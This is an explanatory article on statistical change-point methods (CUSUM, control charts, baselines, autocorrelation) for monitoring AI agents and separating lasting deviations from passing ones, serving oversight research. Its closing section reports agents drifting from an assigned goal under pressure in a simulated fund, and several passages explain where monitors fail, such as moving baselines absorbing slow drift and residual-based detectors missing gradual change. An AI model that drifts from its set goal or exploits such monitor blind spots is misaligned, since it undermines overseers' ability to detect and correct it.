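# Sequential change-point methods for telling a lasting change in an AI agent's behaviour from a passing one

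## The problem and how detectors are measured

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process producing them has changed. A factory inspector measuring parts and an epidemiologist counting cases both want to learn of a real change soon, without an alarm for every chance fluctuation. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions, such as editing files, and reading the results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), for instance, uses a method from the 1950s to raise alarms while an agent is still working.

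Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. At step 12 it wrongly decides that the fault is in the code that reads dates, and it spends five steps editing that code. At step 17 it rereads the error message, undoes the edits and goes on to find the real fault. Now suppose there is a second episode (one task from its first step to its last) that matches the first through step 16. This time the agent never rereads the message, and it keeps editing the date code and revising its own edits until the episode ends at step 60. An observer at step 14 would see the same record in both episodes.

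A detector reads a score, a number computed at each step, rather than the whole record. It compares the score with a baseline, which is how the score behaves when the agent is working normally. The change point is the unknown step at which the score's distribution changes. In the first episode the score leaves the baseline and returns without anyone's help, so the deviation is an excursion. In the second it stays away until the end, so the deviation is a persistent departure. The statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this is the right way to look at deployed language models in general, because the question is less whether one answer is good than "Has the system's behavior changed?"

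The alarm time is the step at which the detector raises an alarm. It is a stopping time, which means that the decision to raise an alarm at step n can depend only on the scores up to step n. If the scores of the coding agent's two episodes agree through step 16, any detector therefore does the same thing in both through step 16. To avoid a false alarm in the harmless episode, it must stay silent during the first five bad steps of the other one. A better statistical method applied to the same scores can't remove this delay, but a better score might, if the two deviations looked different on it from the start. Retrospective segmentation, which divides a finished record into stretches of similar behaviour, avoids the problem because it uses the whole record, but by then it is too late to intervene.

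### False alarms

The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, which is the average number of steps until the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Statisticians call it the average run length (ARL), and longer is better. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per step. Textbooks on control charts also use ARL for the time before a true alarm, which can be confusing.

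A detector with a longer ARL takes longer to catch a real change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, simulates a score whose mean rises at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot. With an alarm threshold of 2, a detector that accumulates evidence catches the change 60 steps late. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but the detector would already have raised a false alarm at step 112.

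An ARL describes an endless stream, and agents' episodes end. Someone in charge of a 50-step episode would rather know the false-alarm probability, which is the chance of at least one alarm within those 50 steps when nothing has changed. If every step carries the same small chance p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the ARL is 1/p and the false-alarm probability over m steps is

1 − (1 − p)^m,

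so that either figure gives the other. An ARL of 741 steps then means a false alarm in about 6.5% of 50-step episodes.

Without that assumption, the ARL can be badly misleading. A detector that sounds an alarm at step 1 half the time and otherwise at step 1,481 also has an ARL of 741, yet it raises a false alarm at the first step of half of all episodes. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, therefore accept the ARL as a full account of false alarms only when their timing approximately follows a geometric distribution (the constant-chance case). The popular detectors meet this condition when the scores are independent and the ARL is long. An agent's successive steps are rarely independent, so the condition is not guaranteed to hold for them. The alternative they describe is to cap the chance of a false alarm within any window of m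 steps, given that none has come earlier, which is generally a stricter requirement.

Repeating a significance test at every new observation increases the chance of a false alarm, because the significance level applies only to a single test. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines what it calls the industry's default practice for monitoring language-model evaluations, which is to compare a rolling window of recent results with the baseline at the 5% level after each new observation. On streams in which nothing had drifted, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

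A long ARL is hard to measure when each record is short. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the first invented statement in a generated text as a change point and measures the ARL in tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits). No single document is long enough to give an estimate, so the study joins hallucination-free texts end to end and counts alarms along the whole chain. The same method can be used with normal agent episodes.

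### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of steps between the change point and the alarm, though conventions differ by one step. When the alarm comes on the first changed step, Xie and colleagues count the delay as zero, while Gary Lorden, who founded the worst-case theory of change-point detection in 1971, counted it as one.

Deciding what to average the delay over is harder. A detector that accumulates evidence may by chance be halfway to an alarm when the change occurs, which makes its delay shorter. No rule has the shortest delay for every change point, since a rule can always reduce its delay at step 10 by becoming more sensitive around that step and less sensitive elsewhere. Theorists therefore fix a minimum ARL and compare detectors on their worst case. Lorden's measure takes the mean delay for the worst change point and the worst history of scores before it. Pollak's measure,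 from 1985, also uses the worst change point but averages over the histories in which no false alarm has yet occurred.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's version and call Lorden's overly pessimistic. But *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) notes that Lorden's measure suits problems in which earlier observations influence the mechanism behind the change. An agent may well be such a case, because a failed command that slightly raises the score may also cause the agent to go wrong.

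Both measures accept delays of any length, which is awkward when an episode has 20 steps left after the deviation begins. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) replaces the mean delay with the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after the onset, and keeps the lower bound on the ARL. This seems a more natural target for agents.

A larger gap is that the classical model does not allow for excursions. It assumes that the scores follow the baseline up to the change point and a new distribution from then on. An alarm during an excursion therefore counts as a success, because the distribution did change, but it is a nuisance to the person supervising the coding agent. Xie and colleagues describe variants of the problem that depart from the classical one. In one, the system returns to normal after a single temporary phase, and the aim is to detect the change before that happens.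 In another, some changes are nuisances, and only the critical change should set off the alarm. The coding agent's five lost steps are a nuisance change in this sense. A monitor for agents therefore needs a third measure besides the ARL and the delay, the share of excursions that set it off, which the classical optimality results do not cover.

### Evidence per step

How short the delay can be depends on how much each score reveals. Write f0 for the probability density of the score under the baseline and f1 for its density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

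log( f1(x) / f0(x) ),

which is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative when it is less so. For independent scores these ratios add, and their running total is the evidence so far.

If a score has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) baseline with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change raises the mean to δ, the log-likelihood ratio for a score of x is δx − δ²/2. With δ = 1, a score of 2 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable after the change as before it. A score of 0 gives −0.5.

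The average contribution after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f1 from f0, written D(f1‖f0). It measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only if they coincide. In the Gaussian case it equals δ²/2. Before the change, the average contribution is negative (−δ²/2 in the Gaussian case), so the running total tends to fall while the agent behaves normally and rise after the change. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds half a unit of evidence per step on average, and a shift half that size adds an eighth of a unit.

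Lorden, and later Lai, showed that this quantity limits every detector. As the ARL grows, the worst-case mean delay cannot fall appreciably below

log(ARL) / D(f1‖f0).

For an ARL of 741 steps and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives a delay of 6.6 / 0.5, or about 13 steps. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay is about 53 steps, which is longer than many episodes. The formula is a limit for very long ARLs, so these numbers are guides and not strict minimums. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five steps for the one-standard-deviation shift.

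### A single threshold

The simplest detector sounds whenever the current score passes a fixed limit. This is the Shewhart chart, and its performance takes two lines of arithmetic. Put the limit 3 standard deviations above the baseline mean. A Gaussian score exceeds it with probability 0.00135, so the ARL is 1/0.00135, or about 741 steps. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation the limit stands only 2 standard deviations above the new mean. The chance of an alarm rises to 0.02275 per step, and the average wait is about 44 steps, counting the first changed one. The same sum for other shifts gives:

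| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Chance of alarm per step | Mean steps to alarm | Chance of alarm within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.00135 | 741 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0062 | 161 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.0228 | 44 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 99.9% |

The average wait of 44 steps is more than three times the 13 that the limiting formula gives, and one time in ten the chart has still not raised an alarm after 100 steps. Adding a second limit, 3 standard deviations below the mean, halves the ARL to 370 and barely changes the wait.

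The chart is slow because it compares each score with the limit separately, ignoring earlier scores. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 simulated measurements, in which the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. All eight later points lie between 1.1 and 2.1 standard deviations above the old mean. The shift is easy to see, but none of these points crosses the limit, and the highest of the 15 comes from before the change. Extra rules can help, such as an alarm after seven points in a row on the same side of the mean, but according to the chapter they cut the ARL dramatically.

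Suppose the same chart meets an excursion in which the mean score jumps by 4 standard deviations for one step, then returns to normal. The chart raises an alarm on that step with probability 84%. As the table shows, it has a 21% chance of raising an alarm within ten steps of a lasting shift of one standard deviation. This is roughly the opposite of what is needed to ignore passing changes and catch lasting ones.

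The chart is still useful where a single action could do irreparable damage, such as deleting a customer database. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, a threshold on the current likelihood ratio maximises the probability of catching a change on the step at which it occurs. That is the right goal in such cases, and it hardly matters whether the agent would have gone back to normal afterwards.

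The figures also assume a known Gaussian baseline. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical thresholds often assume a baseline that is known or has a simple form, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. If 1% of normal steps exceed the limit, rather than the 0.135% a Gaussian baseline predicts, the ARL is 100 steps instead of 741.

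### From Shewhart to Page

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in 1924 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system, to solve a manufacturing problem. Parts always vary somewhat, and engineers who adjusted the machinery after every deviation made matters worse. *Quality Control* (1927), a Bell Labs paper, calls a product controlled when its deviations from the average are no larger than chance can account for. A larger deviation points to an "assignable" cause that someone should find.

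In the 1940s, Abraham Wald introduced a test that combines evidence from past and current observations. It addressed a slightly different problem, that of deciding between two hypotheses, one of which had been true from the first observation. His sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. When observations are independent, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer of them on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) describe this optimality as extraordinary in *Beyond boundaries*.

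This arrangement works poorly when there is a change point, because the second hypothesis becomes true only partway through. In the Gaussian example with δ = 1, a running total that is never reset would be near −250 after 500 normal steps, and would then need about 500 steps after the change to return to zero. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this delay by resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative.

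## Turning an agent's record into a stream of scores

CUSUM adds up numbers, but an agent's record consists of text, commands and tool output. Whoever sets up the detector must choose which scores to compute from this record and set a baseline of normal values. No detector can recover information that the scores leave out, and a wrong baseline produces false alarms however good the detector is.

### From interactions to numbers

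Xie treats each completed interaction as a triple,

X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),

where P_t is the prompt, R_t is the model's response and U_t is the feedback that follows. At step 12 of the coding example, the prompt includes the task and the results of all earlier commands. The response is an edit to the date code, and the feedback is the output of the test, which still fails. The score is

S_t = φ_t(X_t, history before step t),

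where φ_t is any rule that turns the latest interaction, together with the history if necessary, into a number. Counting the errors at step 12 requires only X_12. Checking whether the agent has already tried the same edit requires the history as well.

Like the alarm, the score can't depend on anything that happens after step t. This rule is easy to break by accident. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published predictor that reads the first quarter of each episode. Where that quarter ends depends on the episode's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. They measured AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a failed episode above a successful one (0.5 is guessing). The predictor scored 0.63 at the quarter mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed step by which it had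 read about the same amount. The episode's final length alone scored 0.61.

Xie also departs from the classical model by suggesting that, for language models, we look for a change in the distribution of the score given its past. An error at step 13 means little if step 12 also ended in an error, because normal agents often need several attempts to fix a problem. The same error after 20 clean steps is more surprising.

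### What different scores reveal

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the episode if anyone had used it. Different kinds of failure would have needed different scores to pick up that evidence.

Tool-call errors, repeated commands, response lengths and response times are the scores that take the least computation. They are useful for detecting loops and chains of failing tools, but much less so when an agent receives the wrong document and carries on as usual. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the main monitor caught at most 20% of such cases in any dataset. The coding agent's edits to the date code could also look normal on these scores, since every edit succeeds as a command.

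An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts have similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of the task and the agent's current step should grow when the agent moves off topic, but it won't grow much if the agent works on the right program in the wrong way.

Some variation in wording is normal too. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the output repeatable. The number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of repeats for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly rewording the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was new. Nicholson measured similarity by word overlap, which treats a harmless paraphrase as a change and may miss a real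 change in meaning, such as the addition of "not" to a sentence.

Token uncertainty measures how improbable a model's output was according to the model itself. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes earlier work that combines this uncertainty across an episode or converts it into a probability of failure. Its weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong, and some other measures of quality also stay high while accuracy falls. Uncertainty may add little if other scores are available. *Real-Time Detection and Repair* removed it from the monitor on four datasets, and the AUROC was the same to three decimal places.

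A judge model, a second language model that rates each step, can assess meaning directly but requires an extra model call per step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair* first assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures, then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Gemini caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted data. The low-compute monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same dataset, so the two complement each other.

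Deterministic checks are ordinary programs that test whether some fact holds. One check in the same study recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful episodes. The study's author, Sunny Dubey, wrote these checks after inspecting failures from those episodes, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new episodes. Someone has to write such checks for each kind of task, and a check on the final total can't raise an alarm until the agent gives its answer. Even then, going back a few steps and trying again can rescue some episodes. A third check, on the format of each tool result, responds sooner. It flagged 218 episodes, 215 of them within one step of the fault, but it found fewer than half of the corrupted results. None of these scores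 can reveal a wrong number that looks plausible and arrives in the right format, unless it can be compared with an outside source.

A detector can follow several scores at once, but averaging them may hide a change that affects only a few. The basic monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair* reads 43 numbers per step, of which only four measure uncertainty. It therefore accumulates evidence separately for the embedding, uncertainty and action data, and compares the largest of the three totals with a threshold. Keeping three totals gives more chances of a false alarm, so the study allows for this by setting the threshold from the largest totals in normal episodes.

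### Baselines for different tasks and phases

A score that is unusual in one task may be ordinary in another. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the easy task a 0.1 risk of failure and every attempt at the hard task a 0.9 risk would have an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts, even though it used no information from the attempts themselves. Its AUROC within either task would be 0.5.

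The same thing happens on a larger scale. On 80,036 episodes from a coding agent, a predictor that used only past failure rates for each combination of task and model had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns scored 0.69 overall and 0.54 within a task. Among episodes that lasted at least ten turns, the second predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. But on another 67,074 episodes, from a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed near 0.5 through turn 20.

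These results are about predicting failure, which is harder than detecting a change that has already happened. An episode that goes wrong at step 30 may be normal at step 5, with nothing yet to detect. This only partly explains the weak results, because *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that faults usually enter early. Whether faults enter early or late, a detector with one baseline for all tasks is likely to raise alarms on hard tasks even when the agent is working normally.

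Normal behaviour also changes within a task. The coding agent may spend ten steps reading files, ten editing them and ten running tests, and errors are much more common during testing. A detector that uses one baseline error rate for the whole task could raise an alarm whenever testing begins. A simple remedy is to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the score in each phase from normal episodes of similar tasks, and measure new scores relative to these. Using the step number instead of the phase is easier but biases the baseline, because only episodes that lasted at least 50 steps can contribute to the baseline for step 50.

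The baseline has to come mainly from other episodes, because a single episode is too short to estimate it reliably. Using the episode's own first few steps would remove the differences between tasks, but the mean of ten independent scores has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, and more if successive scores are positively correlated. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too low, normal scores look like a lasting shift of that size, and the ARL of the Shewhart chart falls from 741 steps to 161. The other episodes have to come from the same model, since baselines transfer poorly between models.

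### Correlated scores

Textbook thresholds usually assume that scores are independent once the baseline is known. But an agent's scores are often positively autocorrelated, so high scores tend to follow high scores. For example, after a command fails, an agent often tries again and fails for the same reason. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, explain that this autocorrelation typically increases the variance of the charted statistic, which makes limits based on independence too narrow.

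Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a detector averages each successive block of five. If the scores are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. A limit 3 standard deviations above the mean is then at 1.34. Now let neighbouring scores have correlation ρ, scores two steps apart ρ², and so on. The variance of the average becomes

(1/5) × [1 + 2(0.8ρ + 0.6ρ² + 0.4ρ³ + 0.2ρ⁴)].

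If the limit stays at 1.34, Gaussian scores give the following false alarms:

| Correlation between neighbouring scores | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a false alarm per block | False alarms per 100 episodes of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.00135 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.0053 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.022 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.057 | 57 |

CUSUM adds up successive scores, so a correlation of 0.5 between them makes its false alarms about 16 times as frequent, even though the individual scores vary no more than before. A limit on single scores would avoid this increase if it were set using the correct standard deviation, but its false alarms would come in clusters.

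### Monitoring the prediction error

Widening the limits is one solution, and Chin and Apley describe an approximate correction of this kind for CUSUM that dates from 1974. The standard alternative is to predict each score from the earlier ones and monitor the prediction error, or residual. The simplest model for this is

x_t = μ + λx_{t−1} + ε_t,

where λ is the correlation between neighbouring scores, μ is a constant and ε_t is independent noise. The residual is x_t − μ − λx_{t−1}. With μ = 0 and λ = 0.5, a score of 2 that follows another 2 has a residual of 1. If it follows a score of −1, the residual is 2.5. This puts Xie's suggestion into practice, because the detector now responds to what is surprising given the past.

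If the model is correct and only μ changes, the detector needs only the residuals. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) show in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that the log-likelihood ratio then reduces to the one for independent scores. This reduction fails if λ changes too, as it might when an agent starts repeating itself.

Using residuals also makes lasting changes harder to notice. Suppose the coding agent's score rises by 1 at step 12 and stays there. With λ = 0.5, the residual rises by 1 at step 12, but from step 13 it is only 0.5 above normal, because the prediction now starts from the higher score. With λ = 0.9, it would be only 0.1 above normal from step 13. Statisticians call this forecast recovery. It is a particular problem when telling excursions from persistent departures, since both produce one large residual followed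 by several small ones. The clearest difference comes when an excursion ends and the residual falls below normal.

The extra delay can be large. With λ = 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds one sixth of a unit of evidence per step, instead of half a unit. For an ARL of 741, the limiting formula gives a delay of about 40 steps, up from 13. The delay grows because correlated scores provide less evidence per step about a change in level. Using residuals does not cause this loss, since they hold the same information as the original scores. In Chin and Apley's simulations, a chart of weighted averages with an ARL of 500 took about 5 steps to detect a shift of 1.5 noise standard deviations when the scores were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the same type of chart took about 130 steps on the residuals.

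Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts*, notes that a simple limit on residuals sometimes detects changes less well than a limit on the original scores. The prediction model used to compute the residuals can also be wrong. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) simulated series with a complicated correlation structure and fitted simpler models to them. The residuals were still autocorrelated, so the control limits were still wrong. Agents' scores may well cause the same problem, because an agent's behaviour can depend on something that happened 30 steps earlier.

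*Real-Time Detection and Repair* uses a more flexible predictor, an echo-state network, whose connections are random and fixed except in the output layer. That layer learns from normal episodes to predict the next step's numbers, and CUSUM then accumulates the prediction errors. The method often caught abrupt changes of goal. Every monitor in the study that relied on prediction errors missed slow drift, because each step was still predictable from the ones before it.

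### Fixed and moving baselines

All of this assumes that normal behaviour stays the same, but an agent that learns from its surroundings will change for good reasons. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested how this affects a detector in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated five agents based on GPT-4o mini, each with a searchable memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" does. Each agent began with different answers in its memory, and at every step it asked another agent five questions and stored what it learned.

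The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, measured the distances between agents and between steps, and reduced these to a single score per step for the whole group. When agents never replaced an answer they already had, the score soon became constant, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%. Agents that updated their memories were much more accurate, and their score kept changing.

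Helm and colleagues monitored this score with a two-sided Shewhart chart, taking the mean and standard deviation from a reference window. With a fixed baseline of steps 100 to 300, the score later drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. The score stayed mostly within the limits when they used a moving baseline of the last 200 steps.

The moving baseline has a serious drawback, which is that it absorbs lasting changes. Suppose the score shifts permanently by δ and the window is w steps long. After k steps, the window contains k new scores, so its mean has moved by δk/w and the shift appears to be only δ(1 − k/w). The limits also widen, because the window mixes old and new scores. After w steps, the window holds only new scores, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A moving baseline can also absorb any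 change that is slow enough. Using CUSUM instead of the simple limits doesn't prevent this. CUSUM retains the evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but adds no more afterwards. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM accumulates legitimate learning as evidence of a change.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff, so none can catch all harmful drift without also flagging some legitimate learning. They prove this only for the fixed and moving baselines they studied, and the proofs assume independent scores, which their simulation did not produce. Their method is not yet an online detector, because each step's score uses data from the whole simulation, including later steps.

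For a single episode of the coding agent, a fixed baseline from earlier normal episodes seems the better choice. The persistent departure began at step 12, so a ten-step moving window would treat the date edits as normal by step 22. The case for a moving baseline is stronger when an agent works for months and its memory or surroundings change. Even then, a supervisor could keep a fixed baseline and re-estimate it only after using information outside the scores to confirm that a change was legitimate.

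## How long agents' deviations last

A detector can avoid some false alarms by waiting to see whether a deviation ends. This works well if most deviations end within a few steps, as the coding agent's five wasted steps did. If most never end, waiting only gives the agent more time to do damage. Researchers have measured how long deviations last in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the agent, the task and what they count as a recovery.

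### A two-state model

Suppose that an agent is either on path or off path at each step. Let a be the chance that an on-path agent is off path at the next step, and s the chance that an off-path agent is still off path at the next step. A deviation lasts exactly k steps if the agent stays off path k − 1 times and then returns, which has probability

s^(k−1) × (1 − s).

The mean length is 1/(1 − s), for the same reason that a constant false-alarm chance p gives an ARL of 1/p.

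| Chance of staying off path (s) | Mean length in steps | Still off path 5 steps later | Still off path 48 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.7 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 17% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% | 9% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 90% | 38% |

The last column matches the coding agent's persistent departure, which lasts from step 12 to step 60. Some departures count as persistent only because the episode ends before the agent can return. With s = 0.9, an agent that goes off path five steps before the end has a 59% chance of finishing off path, although it would return after ten steps on average if the episode continued.

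Estimates of a and s come from *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026). Lee studied Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. Lee counted a tool as on-path for a task if more than half of the successful attempts by other model families used it. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

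If the baseline is the rate after an on-path call, then a = 0.181 and s = 0.408, and the average deviation lasts 1.7 calls. If it is the rate over all calls, the average is 1.6. When the score is 1 off path and 0 on path, the correlation between neighbouring steps is s − a, or 0.227. A correlation of about this size quadrupled the false alarms in the earlier Gaussian example, so even short deviations matter when setting a threshold.

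However, the model fails for long deviations. In one of Lee's examples, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub and succeeded in six steps on one attempt. On another, it made the same first five choices, switched to a different tool for fetching data, and then made 32 more off-path calls without finishing the task. With s = 0.408, the chance of that streak is less than one in a trillion. Either some deviations are much harder to leave than others, or s rises the longer an agent stays off path. An average over 35,045 pairs of calls mostly reflects short detours, many of which may be harmless choices of an unusual tool.

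### Counting recoveries

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured directly whether agents recovered from their errors. Two language models separately marked the errors in 1,259 episodes of agents using desktop software and websites, and three researchers checked every mark. An error counted as corrected once the record showed that the agent had removed the problem without outside help.

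| Model | Tasks | Errors | Corrected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44%. GPT-5's figure is harder to compare because its tasks and tools were different and its records had no screenshots to confirm corrections.

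When agents recovered, the median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no separate sign of having noticed the error, so a score based on admissions of mistakes would have missed these recoveries.

These figures also show that the chance of recovery falls the longer an error lasts. On desktop tasks, 55% of errors ended in recovery, and at least half of those recoveries came within two steps, so an error that lasts longer than two steps has at most about a 38% chance of recovery. Under the two-state model, this chance would stay constant except for the effect of the episode's approaching end. How long a detector should wait depends on how fast the chance of recovery falls.

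It may be possible to tell the two kinds of deviation apart without waiting. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on the task and up to five steps of the record, ending at the error. In 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, it correctly predicted whether the agent would recover. Always predicting recovery would have been correct in 56% to 67%. The record at onset therefore contains some information about how long a deviation will last, though something else has to find the error first. The predictor also wrongly predicted recovery for between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that the agents never corrected.

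An agent that corrects one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60% of the episodes in which they corrected every error, 18% of those in which they corrected only some, and 21% of those in which they corrected none. Part of this gap probably arises because agents both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models on 169 tasks in phone apps, with at most 15 actions per episode, and compared each action with a map of the app's screens. Of the successful episodes, 51% contained a deviation or a loop, and a detector that raised an alarm at every one would have interrupted all of these episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded most often but had the lowest score for recovery, which combines how often and how quickly an agent returns to the path. This may be because a strong model avoids the easy mistakes,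 so its remaining deviations are hard to recover from. Better agents may therefore deviate less often, but each deviation may be no shorter.

Small models can be much worse at recovering. According to a judge model used in *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, later recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps in two sets of tool-use tasks. Because Li and Cai counted steps and Duan and colleagues counted errors, a long error carries more weight in the 19%, which probably explains some of the difference between the two results.

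### Lasting errors and stable levels

Two studies appear to contradict each other about what happens after an agent goes wrong. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), agents rarely recovered after an error. Mittal analysed 10,664 episodes from nine models, most of them small or old by late 2026, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long episodes to 44% in the last third. One task required the agent to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, always succeeded with four links but only 27% of the time with 16. Mittal describes errors as absorbing states, meaning that s is close to 1, but gives no recovery rate.

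By contrast, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that divergence fluctuates but settles at a stable level. They compared the word probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation. In one experiment, the models had to rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while users asked for changes that broke the rules. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminding them of their goal reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

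The two-state model can produce both results. If every episode starts on path, the share of agents off path after t steps is

[a / (a + 1 − s)] × [1 − (s − a)^t].

This share rises and then levels off. With Lee's estimates, it settles at 23% within a few calls, though individual agents keep leaving the path and coming back. With s = 1, no agent comes back, and the share levels off at 100%. So neither a fall in average accuracy nor a stable average divergence shows how long a single deviation lasts.

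Dongre and colleagues offer one further piece of evidence, which is that the divergence tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one. They fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

D_(t+1) − D_t = α + βD_t + noise,

and took a negative β as a sign that something pulls the model back towards a stable level. But if the divergence at each turn were independent of the last, β would be −1, simply because an unusually high value is likely to precede a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The first two are almost what independent noise would give, so they suggest that deviations did not carry over from turn to turn, without showing any force that corrects them.

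Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. One of Mittal's tasks asks the agent to apply a series of edits to a short string, and one wrong edit makes every later result wrong, even if all the other edits are correct. A model that rewrites a passage, by contrast, can recover at any later turn. The studies also used different measures. Mittal checked answers against the exact solution, while Dongre and colleagues measured distance from GPT-4.1, and a model can stay at a stable distance from it while being wrong at every turn. Model strength explains less of this disagreement, since both studies used mostly small or old models, but it could help explain why the agents of Duan and colleagues recovered so much more often than Mittal's.

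*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures, including a fall in task success from 87% to 51% once agents drift. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which drift also accelerates over time. They follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of real agents.

### Drifting from a goal

Agents can also depart from the goal itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models a fund to manage in a simulated stock market. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to minimise carbon emissions while messages from investors pressed it to make more money. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens. In another experiment, agents first followed instructions to pursue the opposite goal, then had to switch back. The longer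 they had pursued the opposite goal, the more they drifted afterwards. Padding of the same length caused much less drift, which suggests that agents were repeating the pattern of their earlier actions.

The score in these experiments would hide many recoveries because it uses all the money available since the test began. If an agent with equal quarterly budgets invested wrongly for five quarters and correctly for the next 25, its score would still be 5/30, or 0.17, at the end. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the current portfolio, so that the score could return to zero.

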